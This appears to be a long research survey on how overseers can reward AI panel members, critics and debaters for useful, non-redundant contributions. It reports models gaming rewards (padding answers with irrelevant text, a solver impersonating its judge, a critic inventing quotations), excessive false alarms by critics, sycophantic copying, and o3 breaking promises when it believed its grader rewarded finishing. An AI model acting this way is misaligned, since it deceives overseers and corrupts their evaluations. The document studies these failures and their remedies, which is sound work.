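Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call one form of this problem "disagreement collapse". They take debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right, and measure how often the debate ends with at least one agent wrong. On questions about everyday knowledge, this happened in 80% to 86% of two-agent debates and 43% to 52% of three-agent debates.

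The name "collapse rate" is misleading, because the measure also counts debates in which the agents continue to disagree. If two of three agents end up right, a vote gives the correct answer, but the debate still counts as a collapse. On a harder set of questions, three copies of Qwen3-32B had a collapse rate of 32% but scored 72.1% as a group, compared with 66.5% for a single copy.

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to sycophancy, meaning agreeing with others at the expense of the task. Agents that gave up right answers more often also received higher sycophancy ratings from GPT-5-mini (correlation 0.90). But GPT-5-mini gave high ratings to agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning of their own, so both measures can record the same event. The correlation therefore doesn't establish why agents gave up right answers.

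Copying could also spread ways of exploiting a faulty reward. If one critic finds that invented flaws are rewarded as much as real ones, other critics that read its work might start inventing flaws too. An overseer might then take their agreement as evidence that the flaws are real.

### Keeping useful differences in a debate

Telling agents to resist the others can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues predicted which copies of a model were most likely to switch answers, but not whether switching would help them, and told those copies to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

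Yao and colleagues gave agents personalities on a scale from agreeable "peacemaker" to independent "troublemaker". The best groups usually mixed the two, but the effects were small. Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the everyday questions across 45 combinations of personalities, and some of that range is probably due to chance.

#### Varied starting answers and calibrated confidence

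Zhu and colleagues tried to make debates more likely to start with at least one correct answer. Their system generates ten initial answers and picks five that include as many different ones as possible. The share of debates starting with a correct answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Choosing starting answers for variety can lower the share that are right. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Choosing five for variety keeps all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows. With both models, debates with varied starting answers scored more than two points below a plain vote on the full set of MMLU questions,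 a broad test of knowledge.

They also trained the agents to state their confidence and to use the confidence of others. Let $z$ be 1 if an agent's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $w$ be its stated confidence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for confidence is

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w).$$

An agent's average reward is highest when it reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.61, while reporting 0.9 gives −0.76. Training also rewards correct answers separately.

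Debate with both varied starting answers and confidence beat a plain vote on every set of questions with both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. On the two sets from outside the training data, the gains were 2.6 and 1.0 points for Qwen and 6.2 and 2.2 for Llama. But the vote used untrained models, so training may explain part of the gain. A better comparison is with agents trained to combine answers without the confidence reward. When both groups had varied starting answers, the agents trained with the reward scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons.

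Calibration seems to matter. In the logic puzzles, showing models one another's self-reported confidence had no significant effect on accuracy, and the study did not train the models to report their confidence accurately.

#### Passing on only the messages that disagree

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, reduce repetition during the debate instead. Before each round, another language model selects the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority, and the system passes these to the agents unchanged. For example, if two agents answer A and one answers B, the agents that chose A see only the argument for B. Each agent also sees the previous majority answer and a measure of how uncertain each response was.

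The researchers tested groups of four agents on six sets of questions, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When every agent could read all the others, the method's average score was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than a plain vote's, depending on the model. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the researchers reported the better of two rounds. The method passed on up to 32% fewer messages but took 3% to 14% longer, because running the selecting model also takes time.

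Selecting for disagreement gives minority answers more influence, whether they are right or wrong. With Falcon3-7B, a plain vote did slightly better than this method at arithmetic, where the vote was right 98.3% of the time, and 4.7 points better at predicting which of two responses people preferred. The method is therefore more promising when the first vote is often wrong and agents can recognise a better argument.

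### Where should the reward attach?

An overseer could reward an agent's first answer, its revised answer or its effect on the other agents. These studies did not compare the three rewards, but their results favour rewarding the first answer in most cases. An agent gives its first answer before seeing the others' answers, so it can't earn the reward by copying them. Voting on first answers also produces most of the measured benefit. An overseer can reward either the accuracy of the first answer or its marginal contribution to the first vote, which can be calculated from the stored answers alone.

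Rewarding agents for accurate revisions can reward copying. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 68.3% of the time. An agent that always adopts the majority's answer raises its own accuracy by 8.3 points without giving the panel any new information. If all five do this, the panel's accuracy stays at 68.3%, and the agents have no disagreements to debate in later rounds. Comparing the revision with what the same agent would have answered after reconsidering alone would remove the credit for a second attempt. But the reward for a useful argument would still go to the agent that read it instead of the agent that wrote it.

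The overseer could have the other agents answer with and without the writer's message, and reward the writer for the change in their accuracy, which is the message's leave-one-out contribution. The reward has to depend on accuracy, because rewarding influence alone would favour plausible explanations of wrong answers. The overseer also has to repeat the comparison several times. GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to disputed questions without seeing any message, so a single comparison could easily credit a message for a change that would have happened anyway.

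Rewarding visible signs of discussion is a poor substitute for rewarding engagement itself. Zhu and colleagues report rewarding phrases that signal engagement after their agents stopped engaging with one another. An agent can produce such phrases without using anything another agent wrote.

A group reward based on the final vote covers an agent's first answer, its revision and its influence on other agents together, but in Feng and colleagues' debates it did only slightly better than a reward for the model's own accuracy. The extra runs needed to reward influence separately are most likely to be worthwhile on tasks like the logic puzzles, where agents can check a proposed answer and the overseer can tell whether a message made the others more accurate.

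## When does the reward produce manufactured disagreement?

A reward produces manufactured disagreement when a model can earn more by contradicting the panel than by giving its best estimate of the correct answer. Only some rewards for non-redundant contributions have this effect.

### One vote under seven rewards

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and a panel of seven models decides by majority vote. One model assigns a 90% probability to X being right and predicts that the other six will vote for X. The table gives this model's expected reward for each possible vote, if being right is worth 1 point.

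| Reward | Vote for X | Vote for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Group reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (a tie counts as half right) | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Market reward | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Minority reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy plus a difference bonus of $b$ | 0.9 | 0.1 + $b$ |

Choosing X or Y doesn't change the group reward or the model's leave-one-out contribution, because six votes for X already settle the result. Neither reward encourages false dissent here or deters a model that starts voting for Y for some other reason. Adding even a tiny difference bonus to either one would therefore make Y the better vote, whereas with a reward for standalone accuracy the bonus would have to exceed 0.8.

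The Shapley value does deter false dissent, because it also counts smaller panels in which this member's vote would matter. The market reward, which correct members share, favours X in a panel of seven but dissent in a panel of ten. In the panel of ten, being the only correct member would earn 10 points, so a 10% chance of that is worth 1 point on average, compared with 0.9 for X.

The minority reward favours Y in a panel of any size, because a member who votes with the majority never earns it. Unlike Mann and Helbing's simulated agents, this member can choose to vote against its own evidence.

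The incentive weakens as more members follow it. Suppose all seven members have the same evidence for X and all learn from the minority reward. Once three vote for Y, a fourth would gain nothing by joining them, because Y would become the majority. The panel can therefore settle at four votes for X and three for Y. It is still right 90% of the time, but three members are voting against their own evidence. If the members cannot agree on who dissents and each votes at random, the incentives balance when each votes for Y about 31% of the time. The panel's accuracy then falls to about 79%.

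Penalizing mistaken dissent can remove the incentive. If a dissenter loses as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, the expected reward for voting for Y is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. Dissent then has a positive expected reward only when a member thinks the majority is more likely wrong than right.

### How language models collect a difference bonus

Language models have found easier ways to collect a difference bonus than giving a wrong answer. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model with a bonus for variety among several of its answers to the same question. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If two vectors of length 1 have similarity $s$, the diversity score is the determinant

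$$\begin{vmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{vmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

Two identical answers score 0 and two unrelated ones score 1. For larger groups, the determinant measures the volume that the vectors span, so one exact repetition makes it 0.

The choice of diversity measure affects what the model learns. Chen and colleagues asked each model 100 times for a city to visit. A model trained without a diversity bonus recommended Tokyo 97 times. A model trained with a bonus for the average distance between pairs of answers recommended mostly New Orleans and Asheville, because two groups of answers that are far apart already have a large average distance. A model trained with the determinant as the bonus recommended eleven cities.

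The model gamed the reward on school mathematics problems, where the quality reward depended only on the final answer. It learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look more diverse. In one case, it correctly found that a person had 110 coins and then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the bonus by the response's similarity to the question. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the question. For example, after working out how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

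The gaming stopped when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model, which scores the whole response. With this reward, the bonus barely changed accuracy on a single attempt (76.3%, compared with 76.8% without it), but it raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right from 87.9% to 91.2%. That gain helps an overseer who can check ten attempts and keep a correct one, but it would not necessarily improve a vote.

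The bonus also needs a limit. When the researchers weakened a term that stops the diversity score from dominating training, the share of unique four-word sequences on a set of general instructions rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Paying for difference only among good answers

One remedy is to give the bonus only when an answer is right. In the example with seven voters, a vote for Y would then be worth 0.1 × (1 + $b$), so the bonus would have to exceed 8 points, instead of 0.8, before false dissent raised a voter's expected score.

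*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. The model wrote eight responses to each problem and received a bonus for responses that shared few word sequences with the others or used different formulas. The researchers tried applying the bonus to correct responses, to all responses, and to wrong responses only.

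Giving all responses, or only wrong ones, a bonus for differing from each other sharply reduced accuracy and made responses much longer, because long responses gave the model more room to differ. A length penalty kept responses short, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding differences only among correct responses avoided both problems. Models trained this way, with a capped bonus whose weight shrank during training, averaged up to 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% for a similar method without the bonus.

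Hu and colleagues also give a proof that their bonus cannot change which behaviour is best, but the proof does not seem to apply to the bonus they used. Over a whole response, that bonus adds up to a simple reward for how different the finished text is. In the example with seven voters, a large enough reward of this kind makes the wrong vote more rewarding. The poor results from applying the bonus to all responses also suggest that the proof offers little protection.

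Restricting the bonus to correct answers has a more basic limitation when a panel votes. All correct votes on a yes-or-no question are the same, so the bonus can reward only different reasoning or wording. A model could earn it by using unusual reasoning to reach an answer that every other member already has, even though its marginal contribution to the vote would be zero.

#### A quality threshold instead of a right answer

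Many tasks have no single right answer, so the overseer has to set a standard of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained one model to play six numbered roles that each answered the same request. A role earned a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five answers, but only if its own answer passed a quality threshold. To set the threshold for each request, the researchers had a reward model score five answers from the original, untrained model:

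$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s}).$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores, and $\alpha$ controls how strict the threshold is. For example, with scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5.

The threshold made a large difference. A version trained on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy on general tests collapsed when it used the roles. Adding the two rewards together brought a modest gain in variety when diversity had a low weight, but weights ten and a hundred times higher reduced accuracy when the model used its roles. With the threshold, the model's average accuracy without roles rose from 62.9% before training to 73.2%.

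The threshold did not prevent every kind of gaming, so the researchers also had to penalize excessive length, faulty formatting and answers in the wrong language. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages, which made their answers look more diverse but lowered their quality.

A threshold also lets a model replace a very good answer with one that is only good enough. In the numerical example, an answer scoring 3.5 would pass even though four of the five original answers were better. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while the six trained roles named six different books. Two were classics, but another was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly that seems a much weaker answer. A weaker answer may be acceptable in a brainstorming tool, but a panel of judges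 would lose accuracy if its members moved away from the best-supported answer in the same way.

### Members that learn together

Models can also learn to produce false differences when the overseer rewards only the group's result. The problem first appeared in ensembles of neural networks trained together.

Negative correlation learning, a method from the 1990s, penalises each network when its errors move together with those of the others. Later work showed that, apart from its scale, this penalty is the same as a bonus for the spread in the ambiguity decomposition. If $\beta$ is the weight on the spread, the ensemble learns to minimise

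$$\text{average error} - \beta\times\text{spread} = (1-\beta)\times\text{average error} + \beta\times\text{group error}.$$

At $\beta = 0$, each network learns only from its own errors. At $\beta = 1$, all of them learn only from the group's error, which is a group reward. Values in between mix the two.

If the weight $\beta$ on disagreement is greater than 1, the objective has no minimum. Suppose two forecasts lie a distance $d$ above and below the truth. Their average squared error and their spread are both $d^2$, so the quantity to minimise is $(1-\beta)d^2$. When $\beta$ is greater than 1, the forecasters can lower this quantity without limit by moving further apart, even though the group's forecast never changes. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, prove that the same failure occurs for many measures of error.

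Jeffares and colleagues' main finding is that training on the group's error alone, at $\beta = 1$, also goes wrong. The networks shift their outputs in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel in the average. They call this learner collusion, although the networks make no agreement. For example, if the truth is 10 and two models both forecast 11, their forecasts could move to 8 and 14 without changing the average.

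| | Forecasts of 11 and 11 | Forecasts of 8 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 10 |
| Spread | 0 | 9 |
| Group error | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out contributions | 0 and 0 | 15 and 3 |
| Quantity to minimise at $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 5.5 |

Both pairs of forecasts earn the same group reward, so it does not keep the individual forecasts sensible. The leave-one-out contributions rise from 0 and 0 in the first pair to 15 and 3 in the second, because each forecast in the second pair corrects an error that the other would make alone. An overseer who rewarded contributions would give the second pair 18 points, even though it is no better as a panel than the first. Giving half the weight to the members' own errors removes the problem in this example, because the second pair then scores much worse.

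#### Evidence of collusion

Jeffares and colleagues compared separate and joint training in ensembles of 3 to 10 networks, using eight types of network and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In every case, the separately trained ensembles were more accurate, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1% of photographs correctly after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

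To check that collusion was the cause, they trained ensembles on four sets of tabular data and looked for three signs:

- **Excessive spread.** As $\beta$ approached 1, the spread of the members' predictions grew rapidly, often to well above the group's error.
- **Constant offsets.** Some members predicted too high on almost everything and others too low. Subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of the spread at $\beta = 1$ and left the group's predictions unchanged.
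- **Dependence.** Removing a few members at random greatly increased the error of groups trained with $\beta$ close to 1, but had little effect on the others.

The third sign is that leave-one-out contributions rise. An overseer who saw only those contributions might conclude that every member was essential, when in fact the members had come to depend on one another's errors.

Collusion lowered accuracy because it didn't generalize well. In further tests on image classification, jointly trained groups had a much larger gap between performance on training data and on new data. Presumably, the models' offsets cancelled less well on new examples than on familiar ones.

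The same kind of dependence can go unnoticed in voting panels. If three judges are right on every item, removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero. If each judge is instead wrong on a different fifth of the items, the other two outvote it and the panel is still always right. But removing one judge leaves two that disagree on 40% of items, and breaking those ties at random lowers accuracy to 80%. Each judge's contribution is therefore 20 points, although the full panel is no more accurate than the one with three perfect judges.

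Feng and colleagues avoided this risk because their trained model's partners never changed, so they could not adapt to its errors. An overseer who trains several members at once could base part of the reward on each member's standalone accuracy. In the experiments by Jeffares and colleagues, collusion typically appeared only when $\beta$ was close to 1, so even a modest weight on individual errors may be enough to prevent it.

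### Does assigned disagreement change anyone's mind?

An overseer can also produce disagreement without a reward, by telling one member to play devil's advocate against the others whatever it believes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested a version of this with pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, three models from different developers. The pairs discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The questions had fixed answer options but no right answer.

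At 300 points in existing debates, Qian secretly instructed the model whose turn it was to oppose the message it was answering. The other model then replied without knowing about the instruction. Qian compared these exchanges with the original debates, in which neither model had received that instruction.

| The model that received the challenge | Original debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
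| Reported strong agreement with the other model | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Reported leaning towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changed its answer option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Changed its main conclusion, according to another model | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The instruction made the debates look far more contentious but changed few answers. It did weaken Qwen's support for its earlier arguments. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen's rating of its own previous statement fell from 6.76 to 5.54 after a forced challenge, compared with 6.26 after an ordinary reply. Inkling's rating barely changed.

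Tone had a similar effect in the main study. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when told to seek common ground, and in 10% to 19% when told to challenge each other's positions. Yet in more than 92% of cases, they ended the debate with the option they had started with. An overseer who treated expressed disagreement as a sign of independent thinking would mostly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

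Models may have been somewhat more persuasive when they chose to disagree than when they were ordered to. In the main study's mixed pairs, Qian's figures imply that models changed their option after about 11% of the replies in which their partner leaned towards disagreement without an order to oppose. This comparison is weak because models probably choose to disagree when they have more to say. But the debates do suggest why a sincere objection can work. In one, a model changed its answer after its partner pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the model had not considered.

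Because the questions had no right answer, the low rate of change does not show that the models were too resistant to persuasion. They may have been right to disregard arguments that their partners made only because they were instructed to. Such arguments can do more harm on factual questions. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopted wrong answers more often when they came with a plausible explanation, so a devil's advocate that has to defend a false answer could mislead the panel.

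Qian suggests giving panel members different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree, though the study did not test this.

### Critics that object too often

For a critic, manufactured disagreement is a false alarm. The three critics from the earlier example review ten flawed answers and ten sound ones, and any objection rejects an answer. A and B work as before and never object to a sound answer, but C now objects to all twenty without reading them.

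If the overseer counts only caught flaws, C's leave-one-out contribution is +2, for flaws 9 and 10, the same as when C examined the answers properly. If the overseer also deducts one point for each false alarm, C's contribution is 2 − 10 = −8.

The penalty for a false alarm determines how sure a critic should be before it objects. If catching a flaw earns 1 point and a false alarm loses $c$ points, an objection that decides the result raises the critic's expected score when the chance of a flaw is above $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, the critic should object when a flaw is more likely than not. With a penalty of ¼, it should object when the chance of a flaw is above 20%, and with no penalty it should always object.

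False alarms also add up when a single objection is enough to reject an answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a mathematical proof only if a verifier model accepts it in all eight readings. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs on each reading, independently of the other readings, this rule would reject 34% of them. The rule can still work well with a careful verifier. The researchers had first trained theirs to match expert analyses of proofs, and the complete system outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs it had not trained on.

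#### Rewarding critics for finding more

Some training rewards directly encourage false alarms. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, explain their weaknesses and choose the better one. They considered rewarding recall, the share of a human reviewer's points that the model also made. But a model can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of, and models trained with this reward learned to write excessive critiques.

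The researchers instead used the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the human made two points. A model that makes both plus one other has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.8. A model that makes ten points, including those two, has the same recall, but its precision is 0.2 and its F1 score is 0.33. Wang and colleagues gave the extra reward only if the score was above 0.5 and the model also chose the right response.

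Rewarding the verdict alone would not have been enough, because models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. By the researchers' measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34%. These figures may be too high, because the measure compares each critique with one human's and could count a valid point that the human missed as a flaw.

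*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same weakness in a verifier that learns to predict the scores experts give to proofs. When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn the full reward by predicting the right low score and inventing the faults. The remedy was a second model that checks whether each fault exists and justifies the score. This helps as long as the second model can recognise an invented fault.

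#### Excess criticism in AI reviews

Searching for more flaws can make a critic worse, as reviews of scientific papers show. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using language models to review 271 AI papers. The first was an existing system designed to find as many problems as possible. The second let the same system search for longer. The third used about as much extra computation as the second, but it first checked each criticism against the paper and removed or narrowed the unsupported ones, then looked for new ones.

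| Method | Criticisms per paper | Papers with a major problem missed | Papers with a major unjustified criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 17.6 | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| Longer search | 21.9 | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| Check first, then search | 12.9 | 12.5% | 8.1% |

Searching for longer reduced missed problems by 0.7 percentage points but increased unjustified criticism by 1.8 points. Checking first nearly halved unjustified criticism without increasing missed problems. Removing the checking step raised unjustified criticism again, to 14.2% of papers.

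Other language models decided which criticisms were justified, so shared errors could affect these figures. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared papers containing a planted problem with matched versions without one. Longer search found 96.7% of the planted problems but raised a false concern in 10.8% of the clean versions. The method that checked first found 95.8% and raised a false concern in 3.3%. A reward for problems found would slightly favour longer search, while a penalty for false concerns would clearly favour the method that checked first.

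Instructions can have the same effect as rewards. Dong added one sentence to a code-auditing model's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The share of defective programs it flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points, and the share of correct programs it flagged rose by 20.7 points.

The wording of the task mattered too. When the auditor read single steps of scientific programs with the whole research problem as the stated task, it flagged 87.7% of defective steps and 68.7% of correct ones. It objected to some steps because they did not solve the whole problem. When Dong stated the task as the single step, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. An overseer who counted only caught defects would prefer the first version, but the second would be almost twice as valuable if defective and correct steps were equally common and both kinds of error were equally bad.

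Penalising false alarms requires the overseer to know which objections are false, and the overseer's records can be wrong. In two further studies, of reported results and of data, Dong read every objection the auditor had made to items that were supposed to be clean. Some of those objections pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced when preparing the items. Penalising them would have trained the auditor not to report faults that nobody else had noticed.

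## How can a contribution be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

A marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, and so far both scores have come from an answer key, a set of tests or a later outcome. Overseers need panels most for work that has none of these, such as research plans or proofs too long for anyone to check. For such work, they have to rely on a judge's verdict, the other panel members' answers, or a small set of items with known answers.

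### How scoring errors distort a contribution

A scorer that is equally generous to every panel does no harm here. If it adds five points to the score with the member and five to the score without, the difference stays the same. The harm comes from errors on items where the member is pivotal. On a yes-or-no item of this kind, the panel gives one answer with the member and the opposite answer without it. If the scorer prefers the wrong one with probability $e$, then on average

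$$\text{measured contribution} = (1-2e)\times\text{true contribution}.$$

With $e = 0.4$, a member that really adds 2 points appears to add 0.4. If $e$ is above one half, a helpful member looks harmful. A scorer can be right on 90% of all items and still be wrong this often on the pivotal ones, because under a majority rule those items split the panel almost evenly.

The formula assumes that the scorer is equally likely to err whether the member is right or wrong. A model judge may not meet this assumption, since Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

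### Rewarding whoever convinces a judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes rewarding the debater that convinces a judge, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that the debater with the true answer usually wins.

Debate requires one model to oppose the other, even if it agrees. An overseer learns something when an answer survives a determined attempt to refute it, but only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

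#### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the answer key only to measure the results.

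They compared this with training in which the judge saw the solution alone, and with training on the answer key itself.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic's presence therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Its more important effect came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because an overseer without an answer key could not see when to stop training.

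The result also depended on giving the critic a word limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

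Even with the limit, the critic conceded often at the start of training and rarely at the end. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference to what it learned. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its responses under fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

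#### What the critic's reward measures

The critic's reward differs from its marginal contribution to the judge's accuracy. Suppose a solution is right and the judge alone would give it all eight votes. A misleading critique that flips two of those votes earns the critic 0.25, even though it lowers the judge's accuracy from 100% to 75%. On a wrong solution, the critic's reward is the share of votes that are correct, so it rises with the judge's accuracy. But at its peak the solver was right on about three quarters of problems, and on those the critic could earn a reward only by misleading the judge.

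Kenton and colleagues also tried a reward much closer to a marginal contribution. They kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic for moving the judge towards the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly. It learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was its task, so it could recognise right answers but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy.

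A critic's contribution to a judge can also be measured without training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and argue for its solution to a judge, with or without a critic that was free to agree. They measured the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

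In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions on a few items with known answers before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing.

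#### Debates about disputed claims

Mathematics and code have answers that a judge can check step by step. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge gave an opinion, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly chosen side, and then answered again.

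| Judges | Two debaters: before and after | One adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges ended up more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, although the difference was not statistically significant among the sceptics. Much of the overall advantage comes from how badly a single adviser can mislead judges when it has to defend a falsehood. Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one. An adviser free to choose its side, like the one Elasky and colleagues used, would be a stronger comparison. The debaters also weren't trained to win, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge models that had learned what persuades them.

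In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models debate better when they defend their own views, using 145 moral and other subjective questions. They first asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept only questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four won more often when they defended the side they agreed with.

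This seems to support an advantage for sincere arguments, but opinions shared by the judge and the debaters could also explain it. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the judge tends to share the debaters' views, a model that argues for what it believes is usually also arguing for what the judge believes. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which were sincere, and found the ones that went against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant. An overseer who rewarded the quality of arguments could therefore favour insincere ones.

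#### Learning to please the judge

Rewarding models for convincing a judge also gives them a reason to learn what the judge wants. Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then let them choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did when they were given no description of the judge.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can strengthen a model's tendency to seek reward from its grader. This tendency is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model seeking reward behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the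 task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then reflects what they believe about the grader.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
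|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader, on average, when its wishes conflicted with those of users or developers.

A panel member may therefore behave well under a judge only as long as it believes the judge rewards good behaviour. If the overseer trains all members against one judge, they may also all learn its weaknesses. Their errors would then become more correlated, and the judge would be unlikely to detect this.

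Replacing the judge with an automatic check is only a partial solution. The invented documents described the grader as used for tasks with checkable answers, and the model still learned to follow it. A model can exploit any scorer that differs from what the overseer wants, although an answer key is usually harder to exploit than a judge.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction scores each member's report using the other members' reports instead of a judge. It rewards a report for helping to predict the others, on the theory that people who independently observe the same fact will report related things.

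Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. To score a member's answer $A_s$, a separate model called the expert does the following:

1. It estimates how likely another member's answer, $A_t$, is.
2. It reads $A_s$ and makes the estimate again.
3. The member earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

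$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

The system repeats this for every pair of members and adds up the results. The expert doesn't have to determine which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the members.

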